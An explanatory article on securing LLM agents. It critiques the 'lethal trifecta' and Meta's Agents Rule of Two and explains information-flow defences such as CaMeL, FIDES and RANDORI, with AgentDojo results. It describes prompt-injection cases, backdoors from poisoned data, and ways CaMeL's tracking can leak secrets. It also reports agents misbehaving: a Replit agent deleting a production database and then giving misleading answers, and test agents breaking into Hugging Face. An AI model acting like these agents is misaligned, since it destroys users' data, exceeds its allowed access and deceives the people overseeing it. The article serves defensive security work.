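The recommending agent lacks what *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* calls "judgment integrity", which requires that changes irrelevant to the task not alter the agent's judgment. A tester could add an irrelevant sentence to a claim and see whether the recommendation changes, but couldn't try every sentence an attacker might write. The condition also doesn't cover ordinary lies such as a forged repair bill, which is relevant to the claim and could fool an employee working without an agent.

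### Harm without an injected instruction

Both heuristics address attacks that start with an attacker's text in the context window, but an agent can do serious damage without such text. Sotiropoulos describes a Replit coding agent that made up a maintenance task, deleted a production database, and then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion. An agent that reads only its developer's instructions and the company's own code could do the same while complying with Meta's rule, because it has only [B] and [C].

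An attacker can also tamper with the model before the session starts. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, lists poisoned training data and poisoned fine-tuning data (the examples used to adapt a finished model). Such data can give a model a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the model reads a certain trigger. The trigger might be an ordinary phrase that a trusted employee types, so filtering text by author wouldn't help. A cautious developer could treat the model itself as an untrustworthy input, but then every agent would have [A], and Meta's rule would allow each unsupervised agent only one of [B] and [C].

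A malicious software package can steal data without influencing the model. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* gives the example of an image-generation add-on with hidden code that sends a remote server the user's SSH key, which gives access to other computers. The code runs with the user's permissions, whatever the model has read. A network block on the whole machine could stop it, but a filter on the agent's own messages wouldn't.

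Agents can also go beyond their task without an outsider prompting them. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to learn how the test's scoring software worked.

Keeping strangers' text away from an agent helps against prompt injection but does little against a mistake, a backdoor, a malicious package or an agent that oversteps. Denying the agent access to sensitive systems, or the power to act on them, limits the damage from all four if the controls cover every program the agent runs. Meta's rule treats its three pairs as equally acceptable, but [BC] agents, which companies most want to run unattended, are the most exposed to these harms.

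Recorded incidents suggest that such harm deserves more attention than the heuristics give it. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks the risks in applications built on language models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), security practitioners again put prompt injection first in the August 2026 ranking, although it wouldn't have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. Misinformation, which usually needs no attacker, is among the most frequent causes of incidents. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to stop injections, so few successful ones reach public databases. Unnoticed leaks would also lower the count. Mistakes remain just as common under either explanation, and a company that prepares only for injections will miss many of them.

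### Whether a memorable rule breeds false confidence

Blue41 writes that the lethal trifecta has become the default way to think about the risks of AI agents. If so, some companies are using a test for data theft to judge agents that move money. Blue41 accurately describes the harms this test misses, though it has a reason to stress them because it sells software that monitors agents for them. On Hacker News, ArcHound worried that Meta's diagram would give company leaders an excuse to drop established security practices.

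The defence of these heuristics is that developers need to understand the danger before they can manage it. Willison spent several years looking for clear ways to explain prompt injection to them, found it "frustratingly difficult", and had the most success with the trifecta. Meta's Mick Ayzenberg called the Rule of Two a minimum bar. A developer who would otherwise have connected a mailbox, a browser and a sending tool without considering the risk is better off knowing either rule.

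Both sides argue from experience, and neither presents data on what developers do after learning the rules. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. That gives some reason to doubt that awareness is enough, but the survey didn't cover these two rules.

The charge is fair when someone takes a pass to mean that the whole agent is safe. An agent that fails Meta's rule has a specific weakness that its developer needs to deal with, but one that passes could still delete a database by mistake, spend its budget in an hour or recommend a fraudulent payment. The names may also influence how people read the result, since "lethal trifecta" is a warning about one combination, while "Rule of Two" sounds like permission to use any two properties. Meta's change of label from "safe" to "lower risk" therefore matters, because some people may see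 the diagram without reading the post's limitations section.

### What OWASP's longer list adds

A longer checklist would leave fewer gaps. In December 2025, OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which is separate from its ranking for language-model applications and drew on contributions from more than 100 experts. The table compares the ten agentic categories with what each heuristic would prevent if followed.

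| OWASP category | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Data theft | Data theft and harmful actions, but not false answers |
| 2. Tool misuse | Data theft | Misuse that untrusted content causes |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Data theft | Some, if the developer counts inherited credentials as [B] |
| 4. Supply chain weaknesses | Theft through hostile text from a tool | Harm through hostile text from a tool, but not through hidden code |
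| 5. Unexpected code execution | Data theft | Execution that untrusted content causes |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Theft, if saved notes count as untrusted | Theft and harmful actions, if saved notes count as untrusted |
| 7. Insecure communication between agents | Theft, if other agents' messages count as untrusted | Theft and harmful actions, on the same condition |
| 8. Cascading failures | Little | Some that begin with untrusted content |
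| 9. Exploitation of human trust | Nothing | Nothing |
| 10. Rogue agents | Nothing directly | Nothing directly |

The largest differences are in the last three rows. For cascading failures, Sotiropoulos describes a security agent that mistakes normal network traffic for an attack. Other agents accept the alert and shut down parts of the network, causing an outage. This can happen without any injection, even if each agent has only two of Meta's properties. The ninth category matters because Meta lets an agent have all three properties if a person approves its actions, and an agent that misleads that person defeats the safeguard.

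OWASP's list sorts incidents differently from Willison's test. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) uses EchoLeak as an example of goal hijack and the GitHub MCP leak as an example of supply chain weakness. By Willison's test, both are the same attack, and the same remedy would have stopped either. OWASP's categories cover more of what can go wrong, but a developer can't check for all ten by counting properties. Several of the remedies in Sotiropoulos's slides, such as request rate limits, checks on the origin of software components and monitoring for unusual behaviour, address harms that neither heuristic covers.

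The longer list has gaps too. None of its ten short descriptions in the slides mentions the cost of running an agent. OWASP covers that risk in its other ranking as "unbounded consumption", which rose from tenth place to sixth in August 2026. An insurer that checked its claims agent against only the agentic list could still get an unexpectedly large bill for lookups.

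## Tracking data flows instead of counting properties

The lethal trifecta and the Agents Rule of Two miss some harmful agents, but they also rule out some agents that can't leak anything. Both are based on everything an agent's tools could do in any combination, but whether data leaks depends on which data reaches which action and whether a stranger's text influenced that action.

### A safe agent with all three properties

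Suppose an employee asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's mail about a project and send the summary to a manager, whose address is in the request. The assistant reads mail from strangers, can search the whole mailbox and can send to any address, so it has the lethal trifecta and breaks Meta's Rule of Two.

But its developer has split the work between two models. The planning model reads only the employee's request and writes the steps: fetch the messages about the project, have the other model summarise them, and send the result to the address in the request. Ordinary code carries out these steps. The summarising model reads the messages but has no tools, and the code removes links and images from the summary so no app fetches an outside address when displaying it.

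A hostile email can still make the summary false or empty. It might also bring a detail from another fetched message into the summary, where the manager would see it. But it can't add a step or change the recipient, so nothing reaches the attacker.

This design could reasonably be counted as two agents, each with only two of Meta's properties. But a developer counted the intake and notices agents the same way, and together they leaked a customer list because the notices agent read the intake agent's summary and could act on it. Here the planning model never sees the summary, which goes straight into the outgoing message. A rule has to track where the text goes to distinguish the two designs.

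### Labels and the rules for combining them

Data-flow tracking gives every item the agent handles, such as an email or an address, two labels. The trust label t is 0 if an attacker could have written the item and 1 otherwise. The secrecy label s is 1 if the item is private and 0 if it is public. When the agent combines items x and y into a new item z, the labels follow these rules:

t(z) = min(t(x), t(y))

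s(z) = max(s(x), s(y))

The result takes the lowest trust level and the highest secrecy level found among its inputs. Dorothy Denning published a general version of this method in 1976, long before language models.

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a context window influenced a model's output. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the output the combined labels of everything the model read. This is cautious, since the output may not depend on most of that material.

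Ordinary code has to store the labels outside the model, where an email's wording can't change them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) argues that training a model can't give the same guarantee.

Before the agent sends anything, the code checks the labels. Let d be the model's decision to send, r the recipient's address and m the message. Let c be 1 if everyone who could see the message is entitled to the private data in it, and 0 otherwise. The code allows the message only if both rules hold:

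Trust rule: t(d) = 1 and t(r) = 1

Secrecy rule: s(m) ≤ c

The trust rule prevents a stranger's text from determining the action or the destination. The secrecy rule prevents private data from reaching someone who isn't entitled to it, no matter who chose the destination. For actions such as payments, Costa and colleagues apply a stricter trust rule that requires everything passed to the tool to be trusted.

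A single secrecy label is crude because most documents are private to particular people. Costa and colleagues can instead label each item with the set of people allowed to read it. The secrecy rule then becomes

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

recipients ⊆ readers(m)

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara are allowed to read one report, and Ben, Cara and Dev are allowed to read another. The agent may then send a summary of both reports only to Ben and Cara.

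### The email assistant under these rules

The first example is an ordinary assistant with one model and one context window. The employee's request is trusted and contains nothing private, so the window starts with t = 1 and s = 0. The assistant then opens the morning's mail, which includes a message telling it to forward password resets to the attacker. Because the mail is untrusted and private, the window now has t = min(1, 0) = 0 and s = max(0, 1) = 1. The assistant may still search for the password resets, because searching sends nothing. When it tries to forward them, the code blocks the action because t(d) = 0.

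The code also blocks the assistant from sending the summary to the manager, for the same reason. The assistant decided to send it after reading strangers' mail, and the label can't show that the decision came from the employee.

The assistant with two models gives the code more to work with, because each item has its own labels:

| Item | Trust | Secrecy | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request and the manager's address | 1 | 0 | The employee wrote them |
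| The decision to send | 1 | 0 | The planning model read only the request |
| The fetched messages | 0 | 1 | Strangers can add to the private mailbox |
| The summary | 0 | 1 | The summarising model read the messages |
| An address in the attacker's message | 0 | 1 | It came from the mailbox |

The trust rule now permits sending to the manager but not to the attacker's address. The secrecy rule also requires the manager to be entitled to read the messages. Otherwise, a strict system would refuse the employee's request. Costa and colleagues point out that a developer can enforce the trust rule alone, on the assumption that a trusted decision to share something is intentional. This makes the assistant more useful, but it wouldn't protect an employee tricked by a phishing message into typing the attacker's address.

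### The trifecta as one label for everything

The trifecta is what remains of this scheme when the whole session has one trust label and one secrecy label, and the developer sets both before it starts by assuming that the agent will use every tool. If any tool can bring in a stranger's text, t is 0. If any can bring in private data, s is 1. The agent may then have an outbound channel only if

t = 1 or s = 0

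Updating the session's labels as it runs is less coarse. An assistant could send messages until it opened its first email, which would change the labels for the rest of the session. *AgentKernel* (2026) calls session-wide labels sound but unusable, because a single excerpt from the web makes everything in the session's memory untrusted. Its own design labels each saved item by the sources that support it. But an attacker may be able to write text that obscures where an item came from and so gets it too favourable a label, which can't happen with one label for the whole session.

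### Searching a set of tools for dangerous paths

Toxic flow analysis applies the same idea before the agent runs. Invariant Labs (2025), by then part of Snyk, released a preview in July 2025. The software builds a graph of the orders in which an agent could use its tools. It marks how trustworthy each tool's output is, how sensitive the data is and whether the tool could send data out. Then it looks for sequences that would let data leak and scores each one.

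In the earlier example of the tax, review and calendar tools, it should find the path from a hostile review through the tax documents to an invitation. A person could find that path too, but 30 tools have more than a billion possible combinations.

But this analysis is often no more precise than counting the three properties. In an ordinary agent, any tool can follow any other because all their results go into the same context window, so a dangerous path exists whenever the tools cover all three properties. The analysis can rule out a path only if it includes information about a restriction, such as a tool that accepts only numbers. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes combining the configuration with records of what agents do in use, which might help rank the paths. The announcements give no figures for missed paths or false alarms.

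Snyk's *Agent Scan*, a later version of the scanner, finds agents and MCP servers in a computer's configuration files and reads the servers' descriptions of their tools. It has to start the servers to get these descriptions, which runs whatever commands the configuration contains. By default, an interactive scan therefore requests confirmation before starting each server. The descriptions may also be misleading, as some were in Zhao and colleagues' study of MCP servers.

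Toxic flow analysis guarantees nothing about a session. It warns the user, who still has to remove a tool or restrict it.

### CaMeL, which fixes the plan first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, enforces rules while the agent runs. It builds on a design that Willison proposed in April 2023, in which a privileged model plans and calls tools, and a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text. The privileged model receives names for the quarantined model's answers, such as "email-summary-1", instead of the answers themselves.

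In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains the flaw that the CaMeL team found in his design. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to extract Bob's address from some meeting notes. Instructions hidden in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model will then send the document there, even though the hidden instructions never entered its context.

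CaMeL handles a similar request as follows:

1. The user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the last email and remind him about a meeting.
2. The privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted version of the language Python. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract an address, and sends the reminder to it.
3. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and records which values came from which others. The address came from the email, so it is untrusted.
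4. Before sending, the interpreter checks the policy for that tool. If the address isn't one the user already trusts, it can ask the user to approve the message.

According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only alter the value of a variable. The split may also help privacy, because the quarantined model could be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that hosts the privileged model would then never see the mail.

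Published assessments differ on how complete CaMeL's guarantee is. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* gives CaMeL its highest rating, for provable enforcement, on both injected instructions and data flow. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) note that CaMeL has no such proof, and they found gaps in its tracking. For example, CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a step that depends on a secret changes it. If the secret causes the program to skip that step, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals the secret. A program could use this gap to send an email only when a bank balance is above some amount.

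Another gap is the loop that retries a program after an error, which is outside the tracked part of the system. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it. An attacker would have trouble exploiting either gap, because the model that writes the program normally never reads the attacker's text. Still, the gaps make "provable" too strong a word for CaMeL's protection.

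The usual test for these systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts while facing injections meant to divert them. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks. With its policies off, CaMeL completed 67 percent of the tasks with GPT-5.2 and 71 percent with MiMo-v2.5. Turning the policies on reduced both figures to 37.5 percent, and CaMeL stopped every attack in the runs that finished. Garby and colleagues built a rival system, and their results have a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points because there are only 16 banking tasks. But another team got a similar result on the Slack tasks, where CaMeL completed 7 of 21 with policies on.

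Some of these failures are unavoidable. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. With the policies off, the privileged model wrote a program that would call whichever tool the file named. This let the attacker choose the tool, which a fixed plan is supposed to prevent.

CaMeL also needs someone to write and maintain its policies. Willison called it the first credible defence he had seen that doesn't just add more AI, but he was nervous about leaving this work to users. He has trouble with such policies himself, even after two decades in application security. Frequent approval requests would bring back approval fatigue.

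### FIDES, which hides only what would lower trust

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets its planning model choose its steps one at a time. When a tool returns something that would lower the context window's trust label, FIDES stores it under a name and shows the model only the name. Trusted parts, such as a timestamp that a sender can't forge, stay visible. The planning model can pass a hidden item to another tool or query a quarantined model about it.

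Suppose a user asks the agent to look for a meeting request in the last three emails and add any meeting to the calendar. The planning model's next step depends on whether there is a request. The quarantined model reads the emails and answers yes or no, and FIDES shows the planning model only that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model fills in a form with the date, time and participants, which goes to the calendar without being shown to the planning model. An attacker can still create a false meeting but can't make the agent forward the user's mail. FIDES can also label an answer with how much information it can carry, so a policy could accept an untrusted "yes" but not an untrusted paragraph.

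The guarantee covers direct copying of private data, but not what an observer could work out from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Costa and colleagues thought that blocking this too would forbid too much. Such choices can reveal someone's personal details, as in the leak from the Claude app, where the order in which Claude opened links encoded the data.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on all four AgentDojo suites with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, and the last column is the unweighted average of the four suites.

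| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary, with one label for the session | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

In the second row, using one coarse label for the whole session halved the number of tasks completed. FIDES recovered about 8 points but remained 34 points below the unprotected agent. It did worst on travel tasks, partly because GPT-4o often made mistakes with the names of hidden items. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks.

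According to the paper's introduction, hiding information with the policy checks off reduces the number of tasks completed by only 6.3 percent, but the paper's GPT-4o results show a drop of 23.7 points.

The security results are clearer. Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against the ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its checks off, and none against either agent with checks on. They used only one type of attack, but this is a less serious weakness than it would be in a test of a filter, because the checks don't depend on the attack's wording.

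FIDES can use far more tokens than CaMeL. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both systems to agents that operate a computer through screenshots. The version based on CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and the version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many. FIDES sends its planning model the full history at every step, while CaMeL calls its planning model only once. Computer-use tasks involve many steps, so the gap may be smaller on email or calendar tasks.

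### What the work of 2026 improved

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value has a label. They used proof-checking software to verify that its interpreter doesn't let secrets influence public results, apart from what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. Their agent, RANDORI, first tests its program on a simulated copy of the user's accounts. Errors caused by real, untrusted data therefore can't shape the program, which closes the gap in CaMeL's retry loop.

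RANDORI's programs can also "endorse" untrusted data, which means declaring that it may be used in a sensitive action. For example, if a user asks the agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50, the details have to come from an untrusted page. The model makes this exception before it reads the page, so nothing on the page can influence that decision. The table shows the results for MiMo-v2.5 on the banking tasks.

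| System | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| RANDORI, no endorsement | 54.2% | 0 of 432 |
| RANDORI, with endorsement | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

RANDORI enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, which probably explains part of its lead. Any system that plans first can easily block two thirds of the attack scenarios, because those attacks need a tool that the plan would never include.

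Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks on RANDORI succeeded, both in the same scenario. The user asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Blocking endorsement stopped the attack, but it also stopped the agent from paying genuine bills described in files. CaMeL's own tests had the same failure. Labels record where a bill came from, so they can't be used to tell a forged bill from a real one with the same source.

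*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) moved the check to before the agent's code runs. In its system, TACIT, private data arrives in a sealed container. The agent may process it only with functions that can't write files, use the network or have any other outside effect, and the Scala compiler rejects code that breaks this rule. An agent could therefore summarise confidential contracts and save the result without seeing the text.

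This protects the data even if the planning model is hostile, and adds no checks while the code runs. Odersky and colleagues report no significant loss in tasks completed. According to Garby and colleagues, TACIT withstood all but one of 1,926 attacks on AgentDojo. The user still has to trust the compiler, the library of tools and whatever model reads the sealed data.

Other work tracks data across more than one agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adapts CaMeL to multi-agent systems and provides a version of AgentDojo for testing them. *Tether* (2026) also labels files. An agent's context window takes on the label of any file the agent reads, and any file the agent writes takes on the window's label. Under these rules, the summary that the intake agent saved in the shared folder would still have been labeled untrusted when the notices agent opened it the next morning.

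### Wrong labels and spreading labels

All these guarantees depend on the data being labelled correctly. In their test, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, but a company doesn't know in advance where attacks will come from. If it labels its support tickets as trusted because they are in an internal system, the code will apply every rule correctly and still let a hostile ticket determine who receives an email. Software can also mislabel data. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treated untrusted text as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer string.

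A developer who labels everything cautiously runs into the opposite problem, which researchers call label creep. Labels only become more restrictive as data mixes, so after enough steps almost everything is labeled secret and untrusted, and the agent can do very little. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated, without a language model, how a secrecy label spreads through groups of agents that share a task. They measured the share of tool calls that brought in secret data or ran after the agent had been exposed to it.

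Creep was worst where agents had to pass messages through others. In a task with 20 calls, 4 of them sensitive, routing everything through a central agent raised the share of affected calls by about 5 percentage points compared with letting agents communicate directly. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents reduced creep, as did using more agents. But if every agent can contact every other, 5 agents have 10 connections to monitor and 20 agents have 190. No arrangement eliminated creep, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that developers also need a safe way to remove labels.

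Removing a label means judging that the data is now safe to use or share, and a mistake reopens the path that the label blocked. RANDORI's endorsement, the yes-or-no answers in FIDES and a person's approval are ways to make that judgement. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists principled rules for relaxing labels among the open problems, along with the time that tracking adds to each task.

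These problems may explain why there is little public sign of companies building label tracking into the agents they sell. Toxic flow analysis is easier to adopt because it works on existing agents without changing them, and Snyk offers a version that scans a company's computers in the background. However, *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, described the technique as still in its early stages and rated it "Assess", meaning worth exploring but not yet ready for a trial. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026), published in April, called it a primary technique for finding unsafe data paths but left the rating unchanged.
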